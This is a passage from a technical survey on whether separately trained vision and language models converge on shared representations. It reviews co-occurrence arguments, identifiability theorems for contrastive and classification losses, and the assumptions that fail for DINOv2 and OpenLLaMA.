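The three-event world shows this. Identifying one of three equally likely events takes 1.58 bits. Text reveals 0.92 of them whether it merges A and B or A and C. But the CKA between the image and text tables is 0.96 when text merges A and B and only 0.45 when it merges A and C, because A and C were far apart in the image kernel. Merging A and B would even give perfect agreement if they had co-occurred with each other exactly as often as with themselves (4.5 times in each cell), because the image model would then also give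 them the same vector.

So mutual information alone cannot determine how well two models agree. Proving a theorem would first require deriving each learner's optimum when observations are lossy or random. It would then require choosing a similarity score and bounding it in terms of which distinctions are missing and how much weight the kernel gives them. The bound would also need a separate term for limited capacity. Huh and colleagues do none of this, so the cap remains a conjecture.

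The closest proven result is a theorem by Balestriero and LeCun about a different source of disagreement, namely features that only one modality has, such as the wording of a caption or the viewpoint of a photograph. The theorem applies to an image encoder and a text encoder with k-dimensional outputs, rescaled so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have unit variance. For each encoder, let ρ, between 0 and 1, measure how much of its output the depicted scene explains. Even after the best possible rotation, the mean squared distance between the vectors of an image and its caption is at least 2k(1 − ρ), where ρ is the smaller of the two encoders' values.

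They tested the bound on photographs with five captions each, using k = 32. For a text model trained with next-token prediction, ρ was 0.61, which gives a minimum error of 25.1 against DINOv2. The measured error was 40.3. A text JEPA whose positive pairs were different captions of the same photograph had a ρ of 0.80, a minimum error of 12.6 and a measured error of 33.5. The bound ranks the two models correctly but leaves much of the error unexplained. It covers only the surplus information in an encoder. The theorem still assumes that every caption determines the whole scene, so it doesn't cover text that uses the same name for two events.

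Two other works support parts of the conjecture. In *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment* (2025), the highest alignment that models could reach fell as each modality contained more information that the other lacked, and using larger models did little to restore it. This is consistent with a cap on alignment, but it is an experimental finding. *Asymmetric Multimodal Learning* (2026) proves that encoders trained only to align with each other keep only the information common to both inputs, but DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA were not trained this way, so the proof does not cover them.

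### Photographs and texts record different events

For two PMI tables to match, both datasets must sample events from the same distribution, in addition to the bijection requirement. But people don't photograph and write about the same things in the same proportions. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) studies one such difference, reporting bias, which is people's habit of leaving out the obvious. It found that people mention an object's colour less often in text when the object has one typical colour than when it comes in several. A photograph of a banana shows that it is yellow even when a writer would leave that out.

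PMI divides by the frequency of each event, but this only partly corrects for differences in how often writers record events. Suppose writers in the three-event world record A and B every time but omit half of the Cs at random. The ratio for A and B falls from 0.9 to 0.73, and the ratio for A and C rises from 0.3 to 0.39. The order of the similarities stays the same in this case, but the kernel changes by more than a constant.

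Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models including PaLM and GPT-3 for the typical colours of objects, and concluded that very large models can overcome certain biases in local co-occurrence. This favours agreement between vision and language but complicates the co-occurrence argument, because a model that gives the right colour when nearby words point to the wrong one is not simply reproducing the PMI of nearby words.

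### Different windows and different losses

The two models must also use the same co-occurrence window, measured in events. DINOv2 trains on crops of one photograph, so things co-occur only if they appear together at one moment, while a paragraph can cover several years. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months co-occur in text depends only on the interval between them, and they use this to derive the circular arrangement of months in language models. Crops of a photograph have no comparable statistic, because a photograph doesn't contain both March and April.

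For one class of JEPA, Balestriero and LeCun bound the misalignment that mismatched pairs can cause. It is at most proportional to the difference between the two models' normalised co-occurrence tables, divided by the gap between the directions the model keeps and those it drops. The bound was loose in 300 simulated worlds, where the actual misalignment never exceeded 18% of it. In an experiment on video clips, DINOv2 agreed more with an image model trained on crops of one frame than with one trained on different frames of a clip (nearest-neighbour scores of 0.144 and 0.132). The choice of pairs thus affected agreement even between two image models.

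The last assumption is the contrastive loss, which OpenLLaMA doesn't use. At the optimum of next-token prediction, the score of token y after context x is ln p(y | x) plus a term that depends only on x. Since ln p(y | x) equals PMI(x, y) + ln p(y), next-token prediction does learn a kind of PMI. But this PMI is between contexts and tokens, which have separate vectors. An invertible linear map can therefore still change the kernel between contexts, which the similarity scores compare.

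Contrastive learners may not learn PMI. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) notes that many of them score pairs by cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1, whereas PMI can be arbitrarily negative. Cosine scores nevertheless work better in practice than unrestricted inner products. Rescaling widens the range but still gives every input the same similarity with itself. In the three-event world, the PMI of an event with itself is ln 1.8 for A and ln 2.4 for C.

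Other losses have a related target. *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions* (2022) analyses several methods in terms of the ratio whose logarithm is the PMI. Using the ratio as the kernel gives a different optimum from using its logarithm on the same data, but the difference can be small. In the three-event world, the CKA between the table of ratios and the table of their logarithms is 0.99.

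Karkada and colleagues provide better evidence that the exact loss may not matter much. They derived predictions from co-occurrence for simple word embeddings, and these predictions also matched the geometry of large language models. The geometry even persisted at moderate embedding dimension after they removed every sentence in which two months co-occur. They attribute this robustness to a hidden variable, such as the time of year, that affects how months co-occur with many other words. So co-occurrence plausibly shapes representations well outside the conditions of the proof. The argument still lacks proof that images and text supply the same co-occurrences.

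### The colour study

Huh and colleagues tested their account on colours. The idea for the test comes from *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), in which Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues found that distances between colour terms in language models resemble the distances people perceive between the colours.

For images, Huh and colleagues sampled 300,000 pairs of pixel colours from CIFAR-10, with the two pixels at most four pixels apart. They grouped the colours into discrete bins, counted how often each pair of bins co-occurred and computed the PMI table from these counts, without using a neural network. For text, they put each of 20 colour words into three template sentences, such as "This color is <col>", and averaged the language model's vectors for the three sentences. They did this with RoBERTa, which learns to predict hidden words, and with SimCSE,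 a contrastively trained version of RoBERTa.

They then turned each table of dissimilarities into a three-dimensional map. They rotated, shifted, scaled and, if necessary, mirrored each map to fit CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances match perceived differences. All three maps looked roughly like CIELAB, with similar colours close together. RoBERTa wasn't trained with a contrastive loss, so the resemblance doesn't depend on one.

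The study tests the argument only indirectly, because it compares a PMI table from images with network representations of text. It never computes PMI from text, so it doesn't check whether the two modalities have the same PMI. The co-occurrence windows also differ greatly. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours largely because surfaces are continuous, which is not why "red" and "orange" appear in similar sentences. The comparison was made by eye, using 20 words and no alignment score.

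Colour is also an unusually favourable case, because the words and colours match almost one to one by design. The 20 words came from an experiment in which 51 people named 330 colour samples, and each word stands for the average of the samples it named. Most words are much further from a bijection. Abdou and colleagues think a complete match between language and perception is unlikely even for colour terms, because factors other than perception influence how people use them.

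## Theorems that recover the hidden causes of the data

The co-occurrence argument needs two losses with the same optimum. Another family of theorems reaches agreement without comparing losses. Each of these theorems concerns a single model, and proves that at its population optimum the model's representation equals the latent variables behind the data, up to a simple map. Latent variables, written z, are the unobserved factors that determine an observation, such as the shape, position and lighting of the object in a photograph. Suppose an image model recovers them up to one invertible matrix, f₁ = A₁z, and a language model up to another, f₂ = A₂z. Then z = A₂⁻¹f₂, and substituting this gives

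f₁ = A₁A₂⁻¹f₂.

Neither model's objective appears in this equation, so the representations would still be linearly equivalent even if the two losses had quite different optima. If A₁ and A₂ are rotations, both kernels equal the kernel of z, so the similarity scores are 1.

These theorems require assumptions about the data-generating process, meaning how the world draws the hidden causes z and turns them into images or text. Both models must also recover the same z.

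### Recovery by contrastive learning

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved a theorem of this kind for the contrastive loss InfoNCE. They assume that the latents are uniformly distributed on a unit sphere and that an unknown generator g maps each latent z to a distinct observation x = g(z). The positive partner of x comes from a nearby point z̃, drawn with density proportional to exp(κ z·z̃), where κ sets how close partners are. This density is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on a sphere. They also assume that the encoder's outputs lie on a sphere of the same dimension and that the number of negatives goes to infinity.

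The proof has three steps. With unlimited negatives, minimising the loss amounts to matching the true distribution of partners with a model distribution proportional to exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ), where τ is a constant called the temperature. If the encoder is flexible enough to match it exactly, the exponents must agree:

f(x)·f(x̃)/τ = κ z·z̃.

The encoder therefore preserves all inner products between latents, up to one constant factor. The only maps of a sphere that do this are rotations and reflections, so f(g(z)) is z, rotated or reflected and then rescaled.

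Suppose a set of photographs shows a teapot lit by a lamp that can stand anywhere on a circle around it. The latent is the lamp's position, and partners are photographs taken with the lamp in nearby positions. At the optimum, the encoder places the photographs around a circle in the right order and with the right spacing, though this circle may be rotated or reflected relative to the lamp's.

The result is a special case of the co-occurrence argument. Because all latents are equally likely, the PMI of two latents is κ z·z̃ plus a constant, so the PMI table is a scaled and shifted table of inner products between the hidden causes. The co-occurrence windows for images and text therefore don't need the same width, although they must have the same shape on the same sphere. For example, if image partners are close together (κ = 10) and text partners are further apart (κ = 1), the two PMI tables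 differ by a factor of ten, apart from constants, and the losses have different optima. Both kernels are still proportional to the kernel of z, which is enough for perfect scores.

That shape is the least realistic assumption. The von Mises–Fisher distribution spreads equally in all directions, but cropping a photograph changes an object's position a lot without changing its species. In their position paper, Reizinger and colleagues call such distributions neither principled nor realistic, and note that they cannot describe heavy crops. A 2024 extension by Rusak and colleagues allows different latents to vary by different amounts. Zimmermann and colleagues have a version for latents that fill a box or another convex region, but its loss must use the same distance measure as the process that generates the pairs.

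In simulations, Zimmermann and colleagues drew ten latents, passed them through a random three-layer network to make observations, and trained an encoder on the observations. They then fitted a linear regression from the encoder's output to the true latents. It explained 99.4% of the variance when the assumptions held, and between 98.1% and 99.9% when the latents or the pairs had the wrong distribution. The same regression on the raw observations explained 62% to 68%. Recovery failed when the latents as a whole were more concentrated than the partners, because paired latents were then no more similar than unpaired ones. The conclusion therefore tolerates some violations of the assumptions, at least with ten latents. This test can't be run on natural photographs because their true latents are unknown.

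### Recovery by classification

Ordinary classifiers have a similar guarantee. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul et al., 2024) assumes that each class c has a vector v_c on the unit sphere, and that the latents of the class's members follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution centered on v_c. A generator again maps each latent z to a distinct observation. If a softmax classifier reaches its optimum, its representation is a linear function of z.

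The reason is close to the proof of linear identifiability. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the true probability of class c for an observation with latent z:

p(c | z) = exp(κ v_c·z) / Σᵤ exp(κ v_u·z).

This is the softmax formula again, with z as the embedding and κv_c as the unembedding. We can therefore treat the data-generating process as the second model. A perfectly trained classifier assigns the same probabilities as that process, so its embedding must be f(x) = Az. The diversity condition now requires the class vectors to be spread out enough, which takes at least d + 1 classes for d latents.

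Reizinger and colleagues conclude that solving an "(almost) arbitrary classification task" is enough to recover the latents. The task can't be completely arbitrary because the labels have to fit the assumed clusters. The formula also means that z depends partly on the task, because z consists of the coordinates in which the log odds between classes are linear. Two classifiers recover the same z only if both sets of log odds are linear in the same coordinates. Suppose, leaving the sphere aside, that one network sorts photographs of bananas into green and yellow, with log odds proportional to ripeness r, and another sorts them into fresh and spoiled, with log odds proportional to r³. Each network has recovered ripeness as its own task defines it, but no linear map turns r into r³. The equation f₁ = A₁A₂⁻¹f₂ can therefore hold for networks trained on different objectives, but only if those objectives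 single out the same coordinates.

The simulations were less reassuring than those for InfoNCE. With 100 classes and 1,000 samples, a linear fit explained 99.8% of the variance for 5 latents, 97.2% for 10 and 82.1% for 20. These settings all met the theorem's assumptions, so the shortfall comes from finite data and imperfect training. When the latents were tightly clustered (κ = 50), the fit explained only 65.5% of the variance even for 5 latents. DINOv2's representation has 768 dimensions, far more than the 5 to 20 latents in these simulations.

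Reizinger and colleagues also trained classifiers on standard sets of images with known factors of variation. In one set of rendered scenes, a linear readout of object size from a convolutional network had a correlation of 0.99 with the true size, against 0.21 for a readout from the pixels. In a set of real photographs of a robotic scene, the correlation for vertical position was only 0.71, against 0.44 from pixels. For ImageNet photographs, they had to rely on yes-or-no labels assigned by people, such as whether an image is darker than usual. Linear readouts beat chance for most of these labels, although for a few, readouts from raw pixels did too. These results are consistent with the theorem but don't establish its full claim, because a readout can succeed if just one direction in the representation tracks the factor, while the theorem says that the entire representation is a linear transformation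 of z.

### Whether many objectives are really one

Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer. In their position paper, Reizinger and colleagues suggest that Huh and colleagues found similar representations across many training objectives because those objectives were different formulations of cross-entropy minimisation. The 2024 paper describes the relationships between objectives that underlie this claim.

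| Method | What the network has to guess | Latents recovered up to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time-contrastive learning | Which moment a sample comes from | A linear map, in the simplest case |
| InfoNCE | Which input is the partner | A rotation or reflection, and scaling |
| DIET | Which training image a distorted copy comes from | A rotation or a linear map, depending on normalisation |
| Supervised classification | Which class an input belongs to | A linear map |

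DIET gives every training image its own label. Under the cluster assumptions, it becomes supervised classification when images of the same class share a label.

The family tree explains why similar proofs work for all four methods. It explains agreement between trained models less well, because methods that share the cross-entropy loss can have different targets. The loss is minimised by predicting the true distribution of the task's answers, and those answers differ between a network that predicts the next token and one that predicts which image a crop came from. The shared loss produces shared representations only if the answers depend on the same latents in the same coordinates. DINOv2 may not belong to the family, because it is a non-contrastive method. Reizinger and colleagues say that identifiability proofs are mostly missing for such methods, and give DIET as the exception. They do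 cite measurements in which contrastive and non-contrastive image models often have similar representations, and take these as a hint that proofs may exist. The similarity was not universal, and was weaker for vision transformers.

The position paper mostly lists what the theory cannot cover. The theorems assume infinite data and, for contrastive losses, infinite batches. They describe networks at the global optimum, but models near it can differ qualitatively even when their losses are almost the same. They do not account for initialisation, and they barely cover architecture or the stop-gradient tricks that non-contrastive methods depend on. They also do not explain why some latents drop out of the representation (dimensional collapse), or why practitioners get better results by discarding the last few layers, which are the ones most of the theorems describe. The theorems are also hard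 to test, because no large natural dataset comes with its latents. Reizinger and colleagues want a broader theory to fill these gaps, but so far it is only a research programme.

### Latents that two views share

The theorems so far assume that every latent is visible in every observation. But a caption does not record the angle of the light in an image, so theorems about several modalities must allow each modality its own latents. These theorems build on a result about pairs of images in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021).

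They divide z into content c, which is always the same in both images of a positive pair, and style s, every part of which has some chance of changing. The encoder minimises the distance between the two representations and maximises the entropy of its output, which spreads the outputs as evenly as possible. If the output depended on style, the two representations would sometimes differ, raising the loss. If the encoder dropped some content, it could not spread its outputs as well. At the optimum the output is therefore h(c) for some invertible function h, so it contains all of the content and none of the style. Researchers call this block identifiability because the theorem recovers the content as a whole but not the individual variables within it.

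The designer of the pairs thus decides what the model recovers. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered scenes with known latents and trained encoders on different distortions. When the pairs were large crops of one image, the background colour was perfectly recoverable from the representation, but a classifier could identify which of seven objects was present only 28% of the time. When the pairs differed in colour, the background colour was no longer recoverable and accuracy was 42%. Combining cropping and colour distortion raised accuracy to 97% or more. An encoder trained only on crops and one trained only on colour changes can both meet the theorem's standard yet learn representations that have little in common.

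*Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem to images and text. Each modality has its own generator and its own private latents, m₁ for images and m₂ for text, in addition to content and style. Two encoders train together on matching pairs, as in CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. At the optimum, both encoders recover the shared content up to an invertible function and discard their private latents.

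Their experiment used computer-generated images and captions. Both contained the object's shape and position, only the images contained its rotation, the spotlight's position and the background colour, and only the captions varied in phrasing. The encoders represented shape and position well and mostly discarded what only the images contained. They partly retained phrasing, since a classifier could identify which of five phrasings a caption used in 48% to 80% of cases. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being discrete, because the theorem assumes that all latents are continuous. The violation is mild in a toy dataset, but discreteness is hard to avoid in text. The theorem also assumes that the number of content variables is known and that the content of an image and its caption always matches, which would not hold for a careless caption.

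*Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) goes beyond two modalities. With images, text and sound, for example, all three may share some latents, while only images and sound share others. Its main theorem recovers the block of latents shared by each subset of modalities. Shared latents can cause private ones, but the theorem assumes that private latents do not cause shared ones and that the private latents of different modalities do not affect each other.

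These theorems come closer to the case of DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA because they accept that images and text contain different things, but they still differ from it in two ways. One is that the function h need not be linear, so the equation at the start of this section no longer applies. Suppose the content is two-dimensional and the optimal encoder spreads it evenly over a square. Twisting the square about its centre, so that points near the centre turn further than points near the edge, would keep the outputs evenly spread and the pairs matched. The loss would be the same, but many points would have new neighbours. Two image–text systems trained separately could differ by such a twist, and their nearest-neighbour score could be well below 1. The simulations suggest that training may avoid such solutions. In one, by von Kügelgen and colleagues, a *linear* regression explained 98% of the variance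 in the content.

The more serious difference is that training uses pairs. The loss pulls the representation of an image towards that of its own caption, so it directly trains the two encoders to match. DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA were trained without image-caption pairs, and this loss cannot be defined without them.

### Recovery without pairs

A few theorems don't require paired data. In *Unpaired Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning*, Sturma, Squires and colleagues (2023) consider several datasets that depend on some of the same latents, with no record of which items correspond across datasets. They prove that the shapes of the distributions can still determine the shared latents and their joint distribution.

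Suppose each dataset is a linear mixture of independent latents, and two of these, brightness and size, are in both datasets. Independent component analysis, a standard method for unmixing signals, can separate the latents within each dataset. The latents must be non-Gaussian, because rotating independent Gaussians with equal variance leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Even when the method separates the latents, it does not identify which is which. But if brightness has a long tail on one side and size has two peaks, we can match each of them across the datasets by the shape of its distribution. This matching fails if two latents have the same distribution.

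Sturma and colleagues therefore assume that the mixing is linear and loses no information, and that the independent sources behind the latents have non-Gaussian distributions that all differ from one another. Timilsina, Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Identifiable Shared Component Analysis of Unpaired Multimodal Mixtures*, weakened these conditions by searching for projections that give two datasets the same distribution, but they also assume linear mixing.

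The theorems assume linear mixing, but photographs and sentences are not linear mixtures of anything simple. The matching step also requires each shared latent to have the same distribution in both datasets, which reporting bias makes unlikely. The algorithms are designed to match distributions across datasets, whereas nothing in the training of DINOv2 or OpenLLaMA did so. The theorems show that unpaired data can contain enough information to align two modalities, but they don't explain why two separate training runs would end up aligned.

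### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observables but explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, so that one can translate between the two.

For two observables, X₁ and X₂, Alice's latent is natural if it satisfies two conditions. X₁ and X₂ must be independent once her latent is known (mediation), and each of them alone must be enough to work out her latent (redundancy). If X₁ and X₂ are two long series of tosses of one bent coin, the coin's bias satisfies both conditions almost exactly. It accounts for everything the two series have in common, and either series is enough to estimate it.

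If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Alice's is a function of Bob's. For any fixed value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything computed from X₁ is independent of anything computed from X₂. Alice's latent can be computed from either X₁ or X₂, so it is independent of itself and must be constant for that value of Bob's latent. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other. Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions in which the conditions hold only approximately.

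The shared content in Daunhawer and colleagues' work is an example. If an image and its caption have nothing else in common, they are independent given the content, and either one is enough to recover it. The theorem therefore describes well what a vision model and a language model *could* share. But it assumes that the agents already agree on the joint distribution of the same observables, and neither DINOv2 nor OpenLLaMA has a joint distribution over images and captions. The conclusion is also only about information. A function from one latent to the other may rearrange distances in any way, so the theorem makes no prediction about kernels.

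### Why agreement is not recovery

Two models can have matching representations without having recovered the latents, like the two language models trained on horoscopes. Let b be any distortion of z, such as one that drops some latents and merges others. If f₁ = A₁b(z) and f₂ = A₂b(z), then f₁ = A₁A₂⁻¹f₂ as before, so we cannot detect b by comparing the two models.

Photographs and text can easily share distortions, because people choose what to photograph and what to write about, and they favor some subjects, such as weddings, in both. Suppose that holiday photographs and holiday stories both feature beaches almost only in sunshine. An image model and a language model could then both place beaches close to sunshine, even though it rains on the coast more often than it does in the data. Training on more such photographs and stories would strengthen the models' agreement without correcting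 the error.

Models can also recover causes of their data without agreeing with each other, as do the encoders that recover different content because their designers chose different distortions. A high similarity score between two models is therefore weak evidence that either has found the causes of its data. A better test is to compare a representation with known latents, as the simulations do, or with an independent measurement, as Huh and colleagues' colour study does.

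### What a shared representation is about

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similar kernels cannot settle what two models' representations are about, even if the models share no distortion. They rely on the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor posed for theories of the mind. Suppose that seeing a dog always causes a certain brain state, and that seeing a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. The state could represent "dog" and be wrongly applied to the horse, or it could represent "dog or horse in poor light" and be correctly applied to both. Dogs also act on the brain through reflected light and an image on the retina, so the state correlates with those as well. Correlation alone doesn't single out any of these as the content.

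A kernel records correlations. It shows which inputs a model groups together, and comparing kernels can show that another model groups them the same way. Landau and Keren conclude that this evidence is compatible with a much weaker claim than convergence on reality, namely that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

Comparing models from different modalities narrows down what their shared structure could represent. DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA cannot share a pattern of pixels, since OpenLLaMA never received any. The shared structure could still represent dogs, things that look like dogs, or things that people call dogs, because all three vary together in photographs and captions.

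The best reply is to give up the claim about content and keep the weaker reading of the hypothesis, that models converge on the statistical structure behind their observations, whatever that structure is. Landau and Keren accept this reading as legitimate. It is enough for the theorems in this section, because f = Az relates two sets of variables and holds whatever either set is about. However, it gives no support to the connection Huh and colleagues drew between their hypothesis and convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories gradually uncover the structure of the world.

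A defender who wants to argue that the networks' states have content could appeal to the philosopher Nicholas Shea. He holds that a state represents whatever it has to track for the system to succeed at its tasks. Learning can establish this role as well as evolution can, so trained networks qualify in principle. But on Shea's view, content also depends on how the rest of the system uses a state. DINOv2 uses its vectors to match crops, while OpenLLaMA uses its vectors to predict tokens. Two networks could therefore have identical kernels and, on this view, still represent different things.

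## Which assumptions fail for a vision model and a language model

The theorems describe idealised models, so whether they explain anything depends on how closely real models fit those descriptions. The table compares the pair of models from the opening example with the conditions for linear identifiability. Koepke and colleagues used the base version of Meta's DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B, an open reproduction of Meta's language model LLaMA. In the table, "fatal" means that neither the theorem nor any extension of it can apply, "repairable" means that a weaker theorem covers the case, and "untested" means that the answer depends on a quantity that is unknown for this pair.

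| Condition | DINOv2-base | OpenLLaMA-3B | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same inputs | Images | Text | Repairable if images and captions pair off one to one |
| Same prediction targets | Prototypes, which arise during training | The next token | Fatal |
| Same data distribution | Photographs | Web pages, code and other text | Untested |
| Softmax with fixed targets | Softmax, but another network supplies the targets | Softmax over tokens | Repairable only for students of the same frozen teacher |
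| Same dimension | 768 | 3,200 | Repairable |
| Last representation | Best-matching layer | Best-matching layer | Repairable for two copies of one model, under an untested condition |
| Both at the optimum | No | No | Repairable only if the models are close in a stricter sense than the training loss measures |

The proof fails without common targets. The other rows still matter, because a future theorem might not require common targets but would still have to address the problems in those rows.

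### Inputs and targets

The assumption that both models receive the same inputs fails, but it is the easiest to repair. As with the image and caption classifiers discussed earlier, we can let x be an image together with its caption. But this works only if each image has one caption. Suppose that a photograph has two captions, c₁ and c₂, and that an invertible matrix A turns OpenLLaMA's vectors into DINOv2's. Then A f(c₁) and A f(c₂) both equal DINOv2's vector for the photograph, so f(c₁) = f(c₂). OpenLLaMA would have to give "A dog on a beach" and "Rex enjoying his holiday" the same vector, although different words are likely to follow them. Exact linear equivalence therefore can't hold across all the captions people might write. It could hold only on a dataset with one caption per image, which is effectively what Koepke and colleagues' 1,024 Wikipedia pairs are.

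The proof doesn't apply to models without common targets because it begins by equating two models' probabilities for the same outputs. We could try to supply common outputs after training by freezing both models and fitting a linear classifier for the same 1,000 categories on top of each. If the two classifiers assigned identical probabilities to every image–caption pair, the parts of the two representations that affect the category scores would be linearly equivalent.

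This repair is circular, though. Nothing in the training of DINOv2 or OpenLLaMA makes the two classifiers agree, so we would be assuming agreement about 1,000 categories to derive agreement between representations. The assumption may be useful for describing what the models share, but it doesn't explain why they share it.

### Different data

The theorem requires equal conditional probabilities, p(y | x), but does not restrict how often each input occurs. Two image classifiers could train on very different proportions of cats and dogs and still meet this requirement, as long as both learn the correct label probabilities for every image.

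Language models trained on different texts usually don't meet this condition, because the probabilities depend on the source. For example, different words are likely to follow "The court" in legal judgments and in tennis reports. If two language models have the same vocabulary, this difference is at least measurable, and later results by Nielsen and colleagues can turn some measures of it into a bound on how different the representations are.

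DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA have no common conditional probabilities to compare, so the relevant question is whether photographs and texts record the same states of the world in the same proportions, as the co-occurrence argument assumes. Reporting bias suggests that they don't. To know how much this matters for these two models, we would need an estimate of the difference between their training sets and a theorem that converts it into a difference between kernels. Balestriero and LeCun's bound for mismatched pairs is such a theorem for one class of JEPA, but neither model belongs to that class.

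### DINOv2's moving target

OpenLLaMA fits the softmax form in the standard way, with one unembedding per token. DINOv2 is harder to classify. It is trained by self-distillation, in which a student network learns to match a teacher network. Both networks score crops of a photograph against many thousands of learned vectors, called prototypes, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The student learns to give one crop the probabilities that the teacher gives another crop of the same photograph. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the target changes during training.

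The student's probabilities do have the softmax form:

p(k | x) = exp(h(f(x))·w_k) / Σⱼ exp(h(f(x))·w_j),

where w_k is the vector of prototype k, with the temperature absorbed into it. But the vector that enters the inner product is h(f(x)), where h is a small nonlinear network called the projection head. Users of DINOv2 discard the head and keep f(x). Even if the theorem applied, it would therefore determine a representation that the alignment studies don't use.

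The larger problem is that the data don't fix the vision model's targets, whereas text determines the correct probabilities for a language model. In a simplified version with three prototypes, the prototypes might come to stand for beaches, streets and kitchens in one training run, and for people, animals and objects in another. If every crop shows both the place and the subject, the student can match its teacher perfectly in either run, and if the teacher is always certain, both runs reach a loss of zero. Yet the two runs assign different probabilities to the same photographs, and renumbering the prototypes doesn't remove the difference. Two successful runs therefore may not satisfy the first line of the proof.

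*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* lists no self-distillation method among the members of its model family, which makes sense given this example.

Meta trained only the largest DINOv2 model from scratch in this way. It then froze that model and used it as the teacher for the smaller ones, so DINOv2-base had fixed targets. If two students matched the same frozen teacher perfectly, and their prototypes were diverse enough, the outputs of their projection heads would be linearly equivalent. This partly repairs the failure for two copies of DINOv2-base, but it doesn't explain why the teacher learned one set of prototypes and not another, or connect DINOv2-base to OpenLLaMA.

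### Unequal dimensions and the choice of layer

An invertible matrix cannot relate vectors of 768 numbers to vectors of 3,200. The weaker theorem by Marconato and colleagues covers this case because it relates only the parts of the representations that affect the scores. They call this relation extended linear equivalence. They call the number of dimensions in such a part the model's effective complexity. Two models with the same output distribution always have the same effective complexity.

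In the earlier example with 1,000 categories, one classifier uses DINOv2 to classify images and the other uses OpenLLaMA to classify captions. The image classifier's effective complexity is at most 768, the length of its vectors. If both classifiers assign the same probabilities, the caption classifier's effective complexity is also at most 768. In that case, at least 2,432 of OpenLLaMA's 3,200 dimensions have no effect on the category probabilities, and the theorem does not constrain them.

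The extended theorem can therefore handle unequal dimensions, but its results are harder to compare with measurements. The cosine between two OpenLLaMA vectors depends on all 3,200 dimensions, including those the theorem does not constrain, so two models could be equivalent in the extended sense but have different nearest neighbours because of components that never affect a prediction. The extended theorem still requires both models to assign the same probabilities to the same outputs.

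Another problem is that linear identifiability concerns the last representation, whereas Koepke and colleagues follow Huh and colleagues in extracting every layer of both models and reporting the best-matching pair. DINOv2-base has 12 layers and OpenLLaMA-3B has 26, which gives more than 300 possible pairs. The best-matching vectors may come from the middle of either network.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero et al., 2026) proves a weaker theorem for earlier layers. Let f be the part of the network up to the chosen layer and g the part after it, and suppose that training determines the final output g(f(x)) exactly. If g preserved distances, the earlier representation would have the same shape in every perfectly trained copy of the model. Real networks change distances, so the theorem allows for some distortion. If g stretches or shrinks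 small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, then the representations of two copies differ by a rotation, reflection or shift, plus an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²).

The error grows quickly with L. The square root is 0 when L is 0, 0.46 when g changes distances by up to 10%, and 1.73 when g can double or halve them. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on g is hard to test, but point out that several popular training techniques push networks towards preserving distances.

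Where L is small, this result bears more directly on the alignment scores than linear identifiability does, because a rotation leaves the kernel unchanged. It does this by excluding pairs like models A and C, described at the start of the report. If the map from A's representation to its scores preserves distances, C's map shrinks one coordinate by a factor of three, so L is 2 and the guarantee allows a large error.

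Nelson and colleagues tested the prediction on pairs with the same architecture, loss and training data. For two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the average error after the best rotation and rescaling was 15.0% of the representation's diameter. The best general linear map reduced it only to 13.1%, so allowing stretching, which matters in theory, made little difference between these two runs. The fit was still not close, since just reordering one model's coordinates and flipping signs where needed gave an error of 21.9%. None of their pairs combined an image model with a language model, and the theorem does not cover such a pair because it requires both networks to produce the same final output.

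### Why nearly optimal is not enough

All the results so far assume perfect training. In a 2024 workshop paper, *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity through Identifiability*, Nielsen, Gresele and Dittadi named two obstacles to using such results to explain similarities between real models. Models trained from different random weights hardly ever assign exactly equal likelihoods, and models with similar and nearly optimal losses can have very different representations. The paper attributes the second obstacle to an overlooked difference between loss and likelihood. The loss on a labelled image depends only on the probability of the correct label, but the theorem requires both models to assign the same probability to every label.

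An example with four labels shows how much room the wrong labels leave. Two models represent every image of a given class by the same vector:

| Class | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| truck | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| car | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Each label's unembedding is a fixed vector multiplied by a number ρ. For a picture of a cat, both models give "cat" a score of ρ and "car" a score of 0. Model 1 gives "dog" a score of 0 and "truck" a score of −ρ, while Model 2 gives "dog" −ρ and "truck" 0.

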